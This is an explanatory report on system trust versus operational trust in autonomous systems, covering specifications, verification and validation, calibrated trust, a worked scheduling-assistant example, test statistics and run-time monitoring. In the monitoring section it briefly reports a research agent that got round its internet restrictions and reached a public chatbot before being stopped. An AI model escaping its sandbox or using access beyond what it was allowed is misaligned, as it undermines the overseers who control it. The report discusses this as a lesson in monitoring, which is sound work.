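# System trust and operational trust in autonomous systems: meeting the specification and meeting the user's expectations

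## Specifications, autonomy and trust: the terms needed

Suppose a self-driving car has passed every test that its makers set. It detects a collision ahead and immediately changes lanes, as its requirements specify. The passengers haven't seen the collision, so the sudden swerve alarms them. They may well trust the car less afterwards, even though it made no mistake.

The example adapts one from *The “Trust V”* (2016), by Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger, three engineers at the defence contractor Raytheon. The rest of this report is about the two kinds of trust that such a case separates, which engineers call system trust and operational trust. Both terms build on older ones from systems engineering and the psychology of automation, which people in those fields do not always use in the same way.

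### Specifications and where they come from

A specification is the set of stated requirements that engineers build a system to meet and check it against. It comes fairly late in the process. Under NASA's procedure for its own projects, engineers begin with the stakeholders, who are the customer and anyone else the system will affect. From them the engineers collect a need, which is a single statement of the problem. Goals then set out what the customer wants the system to do about the problem, and objectives attach target levels to the goals. The contract binds the builder only to the requirements, and testers verify the finished system against them.

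The concept of operations (ConOps) comes between the expectations and the requirements. It describes how people will use the system, usually in chronological order, and covers the mission phases, the division of work between operators and machine, staffing, training, and what happens when something breaks. It does not prescribe a design. Engineers use its scenarios to work out what the system would need in each one. In NASA's example, the craft's need to communicate during a mission phase may call for an extra antenna in a particular place, which the nominal mission would not have required.

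Palmer and colleagues observe that engineers usually derive the requirements from the ConOps alone. A situation therefore tends to enter the specification only if somebody has first written it into a scenario. For the swerving car, a scenario headed "collision ahead" would yield a requirement to change lanes in time, but no requirement about the passengers unless it also described what they would see and think. Palmer and colleagues also recommend a "Negative ConOps", a record of what the system will not do. For instance, a nervous person may be more willing to take a test ride in a driverless car if the requirements keep it below 5 miles per hour.

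Requirements also have to be checkable. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Barry Boehm (1983), a software engineer at the aerospace company TRW, pointed out that nobody can test whether a system gives a "real-time response to status queries". Testers can check whether it answers one type of query within 2 seconds, another within 10 seconds and a third within 2 minutes. But "real-time" was presumably somebody's way of asking not to be kept waiting, and 2 seconds is an engineer's estimate of what that person would put up with. Once the estimate is in the specification, a system that answers in 1.9 seconds passes even if the user finds it too slow.

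More exact notation does not remove this difficulty. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, distinguished informal specifications in ordinary prose, formatted ones with a standard syntax, and formal ones in mathematics. Almost anyone can write and read informal specifications, but their ambiguities cause misunderstanding. Formal specifications eliminate nearly all the ambiguity and let engineers prove that a program matches them, but they take expertise and time, so they suit stable requirements. Many requirements are not stable. At one IBM software organisation that Boehm cites, they changed by 25% during an average project. Some of what people want is also hard to write down in any notation. According to the textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, the notion of what software "is intended to do" is informal and must remain partly informal, though engineers capture as much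 of it as they can.

### Verification and validation

In 1984, Boehm gave the standard distinction between verification and validation as two questions, which also appear in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. To verify a product is to answer "am I building the product right?", and to validate it is to answer "am I building the right product?"

A system can meet its specification and still fail to meet its users' needs. Boehm's 1979 paper gives several examples. One team building order-processing software did what Boehm calls a beautiful job of structured programming, but had put too little effort into defining the overall purpose of the system. The result was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. A well-structured real-time system could not run in real time on its user's actual workload.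 Some medical information systems were so far from what doctors would accept that the developers had to scrap them. Boehm concludes that engineers are responsible for whether a specification is suitable, as well as for turning it into a correct program.

A formal proof can show with complete rigour that code meets its specification, but it provides no evidence that the specification matches what the user expects. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, reports an argument by the testing theorist Howden that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another. A proof therefore supports the claim that a system meets the user's expectations only if the specification reflects those expectations exactly.

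Definitions of verification and validation vary, which can mislead readers. For Collofello, verification means checking the products of each development phase against the previous phase, while validation means checking the finished software for failures and for compliance with its requirements. Under these definitions, both activities can end with checks against documents. In National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software says that verification shows that software corresponds to what was specified, and validation shows that the system meets its operational goals. The committee's distinction is more useful here, so in this report verification means checking that a system satisfies its specification, and validation means checking that the system, as specified, serves its intended use.

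Validation can begin before the system exists. Pezze and Young apply it to the specification itself, by looking for discrepancies between people's actual needs and what the analysts have written. Builders who follow the specification will implement any error missed at that point.

Engineers of large systems commonly picture development as a V. They work down the left leg by breaking the system specification into specifications for assemblies, sub-assemblies and components. They then work up the right leg by putting the parts back together and verifying each level against its requirements, and finally validate the delivered system in the environment where people will use it. Anything the testers will need on the way up has to go into the requirements on the way down. Palmer and colleagues note that if the final tests require a simulation of the system, somebody must specify the simulation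 early and build it in.

### Automation, autonomy and adaptive systems

Research on trust in machines began mostly with automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes both an autopilot and a controller in a paper mill.

Palmer and colleagues put automation and autonomy at opposite ends of a spectrum. At the automated end, a system follows scripts and hard-coded if-then rules in static, predictable surroundings. Towards the autonomous end, it uses machine learning or machine reasoning, and its surroundings change in ways that designers cannot foresee. Cars have been moving along this spectrum for decades. Drivers once controlled a car's speed entirely by foot, but engineers have since added layers of automatic control, including anti-lock brakes, basic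 cruise control, and adaptive cruise control, which slows the car according to its distance from the one in front. Because each layer relies on those beneath it, Palmer and colleagues hold that trust must be established in a system's automation before it can be established in the autonomous functions built on top.

In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined autonomous systems as those able to respond, within a bounded domain, to situations that their designers had not programmed in or anticipated. It had in mind unstructured, uncertain and sometimes hostile settings.

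Engineers derive requirements by writing down situations in advance, but an autonomous system is supposed to cope with situations that nobody wrote down. Engineers can still specify the bounds of the domain, a limit such as the 5-mile-per-hour cap, or an outcome that the system must reach, but they cannot list the right response for each situation. So the more autonomy a system has, the more of its behaviour falls under general requirements that allow many different actions, and an operator may have firm views about which of those actions is sensible.

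An adaptive system is one whose response to the same input can change through learning, personalisation or updates. A car has adapted if it brakes differently this month at the same speed, road conditions and gap to the next car because it has learned from its driver or received new software. Cruise control that brakes harder as the gap closes is not adaptive in this sense if it applies a fixed rule to different inputs. A system that picks at random between two routes can respond differently to the same input, but it has not adapted unless the probabilities change.

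The Department of Defense's definition requires autonomous systems to adapt to a changing environment or learn from it, but it helps to distinguish autonomy from adaptation. A car whose software never changes might handle roads its designers never imagined, while an e-mail filter that learns which messages its owner deletes is adaptive but has hardly any autonomy. Adaptation in particular complicates testing. Palmer and colleagues remark that a learning system may respond differently to an input it has already met, so passing a test shows only how the system behaved at the time.

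### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people, within organisations and in machines, and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves that individual vulnerable. Palmer and colleagues later adopted this definition. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter, because someone who could foresee everything the machine would do, or who had nothing to lose, would not need trust. The goals are those of the person who trusts, and the definition does not mention a specification. On this account, meeting a specification gives a person grounds for trust only so far as the specification serves that person's goals.

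Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used when Lee and See were writing, treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Others define it as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See relate these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude. *Trust Us*, a later analysis of trust in AI, connects the two leading definitions in a model in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk to arrive at trust as an intention. Two people with the same opinion of a car may therefore disagree about letting it drive their children to school, because they perceive the risk differently.

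Reliance, the last step in the chain, is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system in control. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Another may have little trust in the controller but leave it running because they are too busy to take over. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since a person who doubts their own skill has more reason to hand over control.

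Palmer and colleagues concede that nobody can measure trust precisely, only changes in it. They propose to judge success by users' patterns of reliance, which are observable. But if workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, a rise in reliance only suggests that trust has risen. Researchers would also have to check whether the operators' workload had increased.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, belongs to the system. It consists of the properties that would justify trusting the system, whether or not anyone does. Engineers often speak of a system "having trust", and Palmer and colleagues do the same, though they admit that, strictly, a system can only be trustable. One of their examples shows why the strict usage is worth keeping. Operator A has worked with an autonomous system and trusts it, and operator B trusts A. When A recommends the system, B trusts it more and may feel less need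 to evaluate it, although the system has not changed. B has gained a sound opinion with little evaluation of their own if A judged the system well, but has adopted A's mistake if A was merely lucky.

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how well the system performs. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of a person's trust against the system's capability. Overtrust, where a person trusts the system beyond its capabilities, lies above the line, and distrust lies below it. Both do harm. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Their remedy is to match trust to capability rather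 than simply raise trust, which would have made matters worse aboard the Royal Majesty.

Trust can also be right on average but too coarse to be useful. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Trust has high functional specificity when people place it in particular functions or modes. A driver with such trust might let the car keep its distance on a motorway but take over at a roundabout.

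The graph does not define what the system is supposed to be capable of. If capability means satisfying the requirements, the alarmed passengers' lower trust in the swerving car counts as distrust, because the car did exactly what it should have done. If capability means helping those passengers travel without being frightened, their lower trust may be well calibrated.

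## System trust and operational trust defined

Engineers use "system trust" to mean confidence that an autonomous car will follow its requirements. Operational trust is confidence that it will drive in a way that makes sense to its passengers.

This rough version is enough for many purposes. But the engineers who introduced the terms worded the definitions in several ways, and these wordings conflict in some ordinary cases.

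### Where the terms came from

The Raytheon engineers' chapter appears in *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues (2016). The book grew out of a symposium on trust in autonomous systems that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held at Stanford in March 2014.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, attributed commanders' and operators' difficulties with autonomy to a lack of trust that a system's autonomous functions would "operate as intended in all situations". In response, Palmer and colleagues proposed adding capabilities to a system during its development to build trust, and testing them along with everything else. Verification and validation would then create system trust. Palmer and colleagues add that an autonomous system also needs operational trust, or "trust from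 the operator while the system is being used".

Connie Heitmeyer and Beth Leonard, two other researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory, where Mittu and Sofge worked, soon used the terms too. They specialise in formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Heitmeyer and Leonard (2015) list system trust and operational trust as the two kinds of trust that unmanned vehicles need in *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, their slides for a 2015 workshop in Florence. They credit the terms to Zwillinger, one of the three Raytheon engineers, and date them to 2014.

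Heitmeyer and Leonard (2015) were concerned about trust partly because of the civilian use of unmanned aircraft. Their accompanying paper, *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Systems*, notes that the US military had flown these aircraft for years, but that civilian bodies such as the FBI were increasingly using them. Plans to fit such vehicles with cameras, tear gas and pepper spray had led to growing mistrust and to calls for more human control.

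### How the wordings differ

| Source | System trust | Operational trust |
|---|---|---|
| Heitmeyer and Leonard, crediting Zwillinger | Human confidence that the system "behaves as intended" | Human confidence that the system "helps him/her perform the assigned tasks" |
| Palmer and colleagues | The trust that verification and validation create, chiefly for the team acquiring the system | The operator's trust during use |
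| Mittu and colleagues, summarising the Raytheon chapter | The system's specifications "have been met" | The user's expectations "have been met" |

The contrast between specifications and expectations comes from the editors' introduction. Palmer and colleagues never define operational trust by expectations in the chapter itself, so the contrast is an interpretation of their view, though a natural one. Taken literally, the editors' wording doesn't define a kind of trust, because a car can meet its specification even if nobody is willing to ride in it. To describe an attitude, the definitions need the word "confidence" restored from Heitmeyer and Leonard. System trust is then confidence that the system meets its specification, and operational trust is confidence that it meets the user's expectations.

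Heitmeyer and Leonard's own wording has a different problem. "Intended" could mean what a system's requirements state or what somebody wanted. Their demonstration uses a simulated ground vehicle that disposes of explosives. They label unloading the explosives before returning as intended behaviour, and returning with them as unwanted. When they simulated a formal model of the vehicle and checked it against stated properties, they found an error in the model. Suppose that error had made the modelled vehicle return with the explosives, and nobody had found it. Engineers could then have built a vehicle that followed the model exactly and carried explosives back to its operators, which nobody wanted.

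Heitmeyer and Leonard's slides mostly make clear which sense of "intended" they mean. They say that achieving system trust requires high assurance that the system satisfies its requirements, which formal verification can supply. So "as intended" amounts to "as required". But on the next slide they say that a model gives a basis for operational trust when people validate that it captures the "intended behavior". Here "intended" has to mean what people wanted, since checking a model against its own requirements would be verification again. It is safer to say "specified" or "wanted" than "intended".

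The two accounts of operational trust also differ from each other. Heitmeyer and Leonard ask whether the system helps, while the editors ask whether it meets expectations. A system can meet one of these criteria and fail the other. If a route planner always sends its driver through the same traffic jam, the driver will come to expect it, but the planner is no help. If a bomb-disposal robot stops because it has detected a tripwire its operator missed, she doesn't expect it to stop, but it may save her life.

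It is also unclear whose purposes count. The "assigned tasks" in Heitmeyer and Leonard's definition belong to the human, who presumably got them from someone else. An operator may want to finish a search quickly when the assignment is to finish it thoroughly. A drone that makes a second pass then helps with the assigned task but annoys the operator. In a military unit, the assignment should probably take priority. Someone using a calendar at home may have no assignment, only things they want to get done.

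Palmer and colleagues seem to have been after the practical guide that engineers needed, showing which features to build in and for whom, rather than a strict definition. They list nine attributes that the literature on automation treats as necessary for creating system trust. Several are expected, such as reliability and a known, acceptable false-alarm rate. But the list also includes utility, understandability and "perceived competence", which they explain as the operator's belief that the system can perform a task. That belief is a clear case of operational trust. They also point out that an operator may need to ask a system what it would do in some future situation, and that developers may have to build this in even if system trust does not require it.

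### What is trusted, by whom, and when

Much of this confusion arises because the definitions draw three distinctions at once: what a person trusts the system to do (conform to its specification or help), who trusts it (engineers and buyers or operators), and when (before delivery or during use).

In the standard account, an acquisition team satisfies itself before delivery that a robot meets its requirements, and an operator in the field comes to feel that the robot helps. The two attitudes differ in who holds them, when they form, and what they are about, so nobody needs to ask which difference makes one system trust and the other operational trust. But these differences don't always occur together, as three people who deal with an imaginary bomb-disposal robot show.

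| Person and attitude | Judged by what is trusted | Judged by who trusts | Judged by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator on a mission is sure the robot will keep to its specified speed limit, which she considers a nuisance | System trust | Operational trust | Operational trust |
| An engineer visiting the unit watches the robot at work and is sure it is helping the operators | Operational trust | System trust | Operational trust |
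| An operator tries the robot in a simulator before the army has accepted it, and is sure it will help her | Operational trust | Operational trust | System trust |

The three contrasts are not roughly equivalent, because in each case a different one conflicts with the other two.

It seems best to distinguish system trust from operational trust mainly by what is trusted, because that determines which evidence is relevant. The operator who is sure about the speed limit can check whether she is right by looking at the test results and the speed log. Whether she enjoys working with the robot is irrelevant. If she then joins Raytheon, her belief and the evidence for it stay the same, so it would be odd to say that changing jobs had turned her operational trust into system trust.

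Still, operational trust can't be defined without some reference to the user and the period of use. What counts as help depends on whose task it is, and an expectation always belongs to a particular person. The visiting engineer is sure that the robot helps *other people*. His belief may be true and well supported, but he isn't relying on the robot for anything, so it is best described as a belief that the operators would be right to trust the robot. The operator in the simulator is closer to operational trust because her attitude comes from use, but so far she has used only a simulation, and her confidence about the field is a forecast.

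From here on, system trust means a person's confidence that a system behaves as its specification requires. Anyone can have it, at any time. Operational trust means a user's confidence, while using a system, that it does what they expect and helps with their task. An operator can have both kinds of trust, or one without the other. On one reading of "as intended", the commanders and operators in the Defense Science Board's complaint doubted that systems met their specifications, which means they lacked system trust.

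Some people matter even though they have neither attitude. An example is someone standing in a crowd under a police drone that carries pepper spray. She isn't a user, and the drone isn't helping her. She may be confident that it will release the spray exactly when its specification requires, and that may be what worries her. Some of the mistrust that Heitmeyer and Leonard describe was probably of this kind. Neither verification nor a better interface for the operator would have reassured such a person.

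### Could a better specification close the gap?

One might object that the distinction only reflects poor specifications. On this view, engineers should find out what users expect and include it in the specification. Meeting the specification would then mean meeting users' expectations, and there would be only one kind of trust.

Systems engineers distinguish functional requirements, which define what a system should do, from non-functional requirements, which define the qualities it should have. Palmer and colleagues propose adding "trustability" to the non-functional requirements. They remark that they have not seen it on anyone's list, though two of the lists they cite have 56 and 65 entries. Turning a user's expectation into a requirement moves the boundary between system trust and operational trust. For example, a passenger's wish to know why a car has changed lanes bears only on operational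 trust until the specification requires the car to explain. After that, a car that doesn't explain also fails its specification.

The user sometimes sets the boundary between system trust and operational trust. In 2014 a working group on the verification of autonomous systems pointed out that specifications arrive at different times. Some are part of the task definition, such as "get me ice cream instead of milk", according to notes in Robotistry's *Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group Meeting*. A household robot's makers could not have tested for this particular errand, but once the user has made the request, bringing milk is wrong by any standard. The specification for a system that takes instructions therefore includes the user's latest request as well as a standing document.

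A gap remains between what the user says and what she expects because people delegate to avoid spelling everything out. The user presumably expects the ice cream to arrive frozen and at a reasonable price, though she didn't say so. Stating every such expectation would have taken her longer than going to the shop herself, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Engineers also can't write some expectations down. Palmer and colleagues observe that a concept of operations may specify an interface but rarely a *superior* one, because engineers lack the language to describe one. Yet they think the interface may matter more to an operator than anything else about the system.

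Users also expect different things. One passenger wants to hear about every lane change, while another wants to sleep. A specification can include a setting for this, but somebody must choose the default, and it will be wrong for one of them, so a specification could at best match one user's expectations at one time.

The most serious difficulty is that the specification itself can contain mistakes. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) says such systems should continue to function appropriately despite design defects, unanticipated situations, missing data and deliberate attacks. If the defect is in the requirements, "appropriately" must refer to some standard outside the specification. People use such a standard when they say that a system did the wrong thing even though it met its specification, and they would still need one however long the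 specification became.

### Two senses of "expect"

The word "expectation" is also ambiguous. "I expect the train to be late" is a prediction, while "I expect you to be on time" usually expresses what the speaker feels entitled to. Someone can say the second with every reason to think the other person will be late again, and still be cross when it happens.

Likewise, a user who expects a system to do something may be predicting that it will or thinking that it ought to. Someone who has long owned a printer that jams on every tenth page predicts the jams, but still thinks the printer ought to work without them. The swerving car is the reverse case. Its passengers didn't predict the swerve, but if they had known about the collision ahead, they would surely have said that the car ought to change lanes.

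The two failures call for different remedies. If users cannot predict a system that behaves well, they need to know more about it. Telling the passengers about the collision might be enough. If users correctly predict that a system will behave badly, more information about its behavior won't help. Somebody should fix the system or, if the users want something unreasonable, explain why they can't have it.

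Operational trust involves both senses of expectation, prediction and entitlement. Prediction alone isn't enough, since the owner of the printer can predict its behavior very well and still doesn't trust it with her thesis. Lee and See's definition of trust supports this, because it concerns help in achieving one's goals, and a machine can be predictable without being helpful. But operators also need predictions to decide when to step in. An operator who knows that a robot always drifts left on gravel can correct for it, and may do better with it than with a robot that drifts less often but at random.

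If a company reports that its product meets users' expectations, readers should ask which sense of "expectations" it means. When expectations are predictions, the company can improve its results by making the product behave as people predicted or, at much lower cost, by letting people get used to how it behaves.

Users can be wrong about what they are entitled to. A passenger who is late may feel strongly that her car ought to do 90 miles per hour. If the car won't go that fast, it fails to meet her expectation, but it isn't defective. So a system that disappoints its user doesn't necessarily need to change. The user's expectation conflicts with the specification, and somebody still has to work out which is right.

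### A thousand bookings

In an invented example, a company gives its staff an assistant that arranges meetings. Its specification requires it to book the earliest slot between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. that is free in everyone's calendar, in a room with enough seats, and to report back if there is no such slot. The assistant makes 1,000 bookings. A tester checks each booking against the specification, and the user says whether the assistant did what it ought to have done, so "expectation" here means what the user is entitled to.

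| | Meets the user's expectation | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meets the specification | 890 | 100 | 990 |
| Does not meet the specification | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

Most of the bookings are routine. For example, a user asks for an hour with two colleagues, and the assistant books the first free slot, on Tuesday at 11, in a room for four. This booking is one of the 890 that satisfy both the tester and the user.

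One of the 100 is a meeting with a client at 9 a.m. on Monday. The client's calendar is free then because his overnight flight lands at 7, and people don't usually schedule anything right after a night on a plane. The assistant has followed the specification exactly, but the user has to write an apology for the booking.

In eight cases, the assistant breaks the specification but meets the user's expectations. For example, three colleagues have no common slot before 5 p.m. all week, so the assistant books them in for 5.15 when it should have reported back. The user is delighted, because she would have picked 5.15 herself. In the remaining two cases, the assistant puts nine people in a room for four, which meets neither the specification nor the user's expectations.

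The assistant met the specification in 990 of 1,000 bookings (99.0%) and the user's expectations in 898 (89.8%). These rates describe bookings, not anyone's trust, but each kind of trust can be calibrated to one of them. A tester who is nearly certain that the next booking will meet the specification is well calibrated, but a user who is nearly certain that it will suit her is overconfident, since about one in ten won't. She may well have become nearly certain because someone told her that the assistant was 99% accurate.

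The table also shows how much engineers and users would each see of the other's problem. Suppose that users complain about every booking that fails their expectations. The engineers receive 102 complaints and find that the assistant met its specification in 100 of them. They could close 98% of the complaints as "working as designed" and be right about the design. Users would report only two of the ten bookings that broke the specification.

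Now suppose the engineers fix the ten violations. The eight people who were happy with their irregular bookings are instead told that no slot is available, and suppose they are less happy with that. If the two overcrowded meetings now go well, the assistant meets expectations in 892 cases. If the users dislike something else about those meetings, it does so in 890. The rate therefore falls from 89.8% to 89.2% or 89.0%, even though conformity has risen to 100%. Real progress on the 100 cases where the assistant followed its specification but didn't meet expectations would require a change to the specification, perhaps a rule about flights.

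One can't reconstruct the table from the two percentages alone. Given 990 and 898, the number of bookings that satisfy both standards must be at least 888, because 990 plus 898 exceeds the total by that much, and at most 898, the smaller of the two counts. The range is narrow only because conformity is so high. If conformity were 90%, the overlap could lie anywhere between 798 and 898, and the engineers would have little idea how many complaints concerned violations of the specification. To find out, they would have to record both verdicts for the same bookings.

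Finally, expectation can mean prediction. Over several months, users learn that the assistant ignores flights and school runs, so they can now predict 60 of the 100 awkward bookings. If they also predicted the 898 bookings they approved of, the assistant behaves as predicted in 958 cases, or 95.8%. The assistant has not improved, and users still think it got 102 bookings wrong.

### Verification, trustworthiness and other neighbours

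Heitmeyer and Leonard more or less pair system trust with verification, which concerns the specification, and operational trust with validation, which concerns the intended use. The paired terms are still distinct, because verification and validation are activities and trust is an attitude. Testers can verify a system carefully without leading anyone else to trust it if nobody reads their report, and a user can have complete operational trust in a system that no one ever validated.

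The pairing is only approximate, even as a rule about which activity supports which attitude. One requirement in Heitmeyer and Leonard's slides is that the system must notify the operator within half a second if two unmanned aircraft are on a collision course. A proof that it always does so is a strong reason for system trust. It gives the operator less reason for operational trust, because she also needs to notice the alert, understand it and have enough time left to act. Validation should cover these steps too, but it covers them only for the operators and situations in the trial, and this operator may be more tired than those operators were.

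Heitmeyer and Leonard also disagree with Palmer and colleagues at Raytheon about where validation belongs. They treat it as a way to achieve operational trust, while Palmer and colleagues say that verifying *and* validating a system creates system trust, and that operational trust begins when operators start using it. They can disagree because the three contrasts classify validation differently. Validation tests whether a system helps, so going by what is trusted, it belongs with operational trust. Going by who trusts and when, it fits better with system trust, because it mostly happens before delivery and reassures the buyer.

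Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) would involve users earlier in the process. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, they argue that verification and validation of autonomous systems should include evaluations of trustworthiness, based on transparency and scenario-based training. If this works, users would already have a basis for some operational trust when the system is delivered.

Trustworthiness is easier to distinguish from both kinds of trust, because it is a property of the system. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) treats trust as the user's belief that a system will be helpful and safe in a given scenario, and trustworthiness as its counterpart in the system. This kind of trust is close to operational trust and doesn't require a specification. But if there are two kinds of trust, there should also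 be two kinds of trustworthiness, which are the system's actual tendency to conform to its specification and its actual tendency to do what a particular user expects and needs. The scheduling assistant has a great deal of the first and rather less of the second, so whether it is trustworthy depends on which kind is meant.

This report defines trustworthiness as what would *justify* trust, whereas *Trustworthiness of autonomous systems* (2018) calls it a property that *engenders* trust in others. A confident voice and a polished screen can engender trust in a system that deserves none, but they don't make the system more trustworthy under this report's definition.

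Researchers disagree about whether engineers can build trust into a system. Palmer and colleagues say that engineers can and must, and compare trust to quality, which testing cannot add at the end. Tate, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, denies that designers can build in any kind of trust that matters. He also thinks it is not useful to speak of trust in AI as a single thing.

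Tate is right that trust is an attitude people hold, and that nobody can install it in a vehicle. But Palmer and colleagues don't really deny this, since they hold that operational trust begins only in use. They want to build in features that would give people grounds for trust. These features matter a good deal, but whether they lead anyone to trust the system, or to trust it to the right degree, depends on what happens in use. So the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Tate's point still counts against declaring operational trust complete before anyone has operated the system.

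Other writers may use these terms differently. Nicole Blatt used "operational trust" in 2004, a decade before the Raytheon chapter, as the title of a conference paper on the human side of network-centric warfare, in which forces fight by sharing information over networks. She may not have meant the same thing by it.

More often, authors use the single word "trust" for both attitudes together. *Trusted Partners*, a brief on human-machine teams from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish "defined tasks and goals". How often the scheduling assistant accomplishes its task depends on who defines it. The rate is 99.0% if the specification defines the task as finding the earliest free slot, and 89.8% if the user defines it as arranging a meeting that people can sensibly attend.

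## Measuring whether a system meets its specification

Suppose two people are both 99% sure that a scheduling assistant's next booking will meet its specification. One has checked all 1,000 of its past bookings and found ten violations, while the other is confident because they liked the company's website. Their confidence is equally accurate, but only the first person would have been less confident if 300 of those bookings had violated the specification.

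Conformity is how far a system does what its specification requires, and confidence is how sure a person is that it does. The two need separate measurements. A questionnaire can measure confidence, but the answers are not evidence of conformity. System trust is warranted when a person's confidence depends on the evidence about conformity, so that worse evidence would have made them less sure.

Whether a system meets its specification is harder to measure than whether it meets the user's expectations, because the answer depends partly on what the system would do in situations that have not come up. Engineers have to infer this from proofs, tests and monitoring, each of which leaves something different unchecked.

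### Proofs about a model

A formal proof can cover every situation that a mathematical model of a system allows. Heitmeyer and Leonard describe a weapons control panel program of about 30,000 lines. The contractor's requirements document had more than 250 variables, and analysts took two weeks to translate it into a formal model. They then ran a model checker, software that searches the states a model can reach for any that break a stated property, and found that the model violated all six of the panel's safety properties.

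The analysts found these faults through verification, by checking a model against stated properties. Unless the translation introduced the faults, they were in the requirements, and programmers who followed the requirements exactly would have built an unsafe panel. So verification can sometimes find mistakes in a specification when one part conflicts with another, as the required behaviour did here with the required safety. It would not have found a seventh hazard that nobody had written down.

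The case of the simulated ground vehicle that brought explosive ordnance home is harder to classify. Heitmeyer and Leonard connected their formal-methods simulator to eBotworks, a 3D simulator for unmanned ground vehicles. The formal model controlled the vehicle, and eBotworks simulated the roads, packages and movement. Checking properties during the simulation exposed the error. They call the exercise validation, but by the definitions used here, comparing a run with a stated property is verification. The simulation also let people watch the vehicle bring the ordnance home, which helped them judge whether the model did what they wanted. It is probably fairest to say that verification caught the error during a validation exercise.

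A proof about a model supports system trust only if the running system matches the model. The developers of one cryptographic device demonstrated that its C code satisfied the formal model, as part of the device's security certification. Even then, a proof depends on assumptions about everything outside the software. For example, engineers might prove that a vehicle's controller never starts for home while the load sensor reads "loaded", but the vehicle could still bring a bomb back if the sensor wrongly reads "empty".

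Engineers can also find errors while writing a formal specification, before they prove anything about the system. Heitmeyer and Leonard mention a software module that handles failures in the International Space Station's thermal radiator. Analysts found two serious errors when they translated the module's requirements into a formal specification.

### Tests without a failure

Tests examine the actual system, but only on a sample of occasions. A system that passes every test could still have a failure rate above zero, and a short calculation shows how high that rate could be.

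Let p be the fraction of occasions on which the system fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Thus 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below about 0.1%. An assistant that makes 100,000 bookings a year with a failure rate just under 0.1% would still get nearly 100 of them wrong.

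The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, at most about one in twenty sets of 300 trials would have no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system's rate is below 1%, since that also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing. The 1% upper limit applies only when there are no failures, and a single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%.

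The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose an engineer sends a robot over the same 30 obstacles ten times each, and it behaves identically each time it repeats an obstacle. She logs 300 runs without a failure, but she has only 30 trials' worth of evidence, so the limit is about 9.5%.

Test conditions must also resemble the conditions of use. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments. When clinics adopted such systems, costs rose and detection rates did not improve. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

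The system must also stay the same, because a limit established before an update applies only to the old version. Finally, testers must be able to recognise a failure, which is easy if a robot falls off a ramp but much harder if a chatbot gives a slightly evasive answer.

### Monitoring at run time

A run-time monitor checks a system's behaviour against stated rules while people are using it, so it tests the system under real conditions. Heitmeyer and Leonard's simulator also logs each change of state and alerts the user when a stated property fails. Engineers could build the same check into a working vehicle.

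An alert may still come too late to prevent harm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, during the training of an internal OpenAI research model, an agent that should have been working offline got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected the violation and alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later.

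The absence of alerts from a monitor is evidence that a system meets its specification only to the extent that the monitor would have detected violations. If the monitor catches half of them, 300 tasks without an alert are worth about as much as 150 clean trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. Engineers can estimate the detection rate by planting violations and counting how many the monitor catches.

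### Assurance cases, and whether designers can build trust in

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. For example, an assurance case for a bomb-disposal vehicle might claim that it will bring explosives home on fewer than one mission in 500. The evidence might include a proof that the controller never starts for home while the load sensor reads "loaded", a review showing that the code matches the model, and 3,000 trials in which the sensor never missed a load, which puts its miss rate below about 0.1%. A regulator who doubts the conclusion can then question specific evidence, such as whether anyone tested the sensor in mud.

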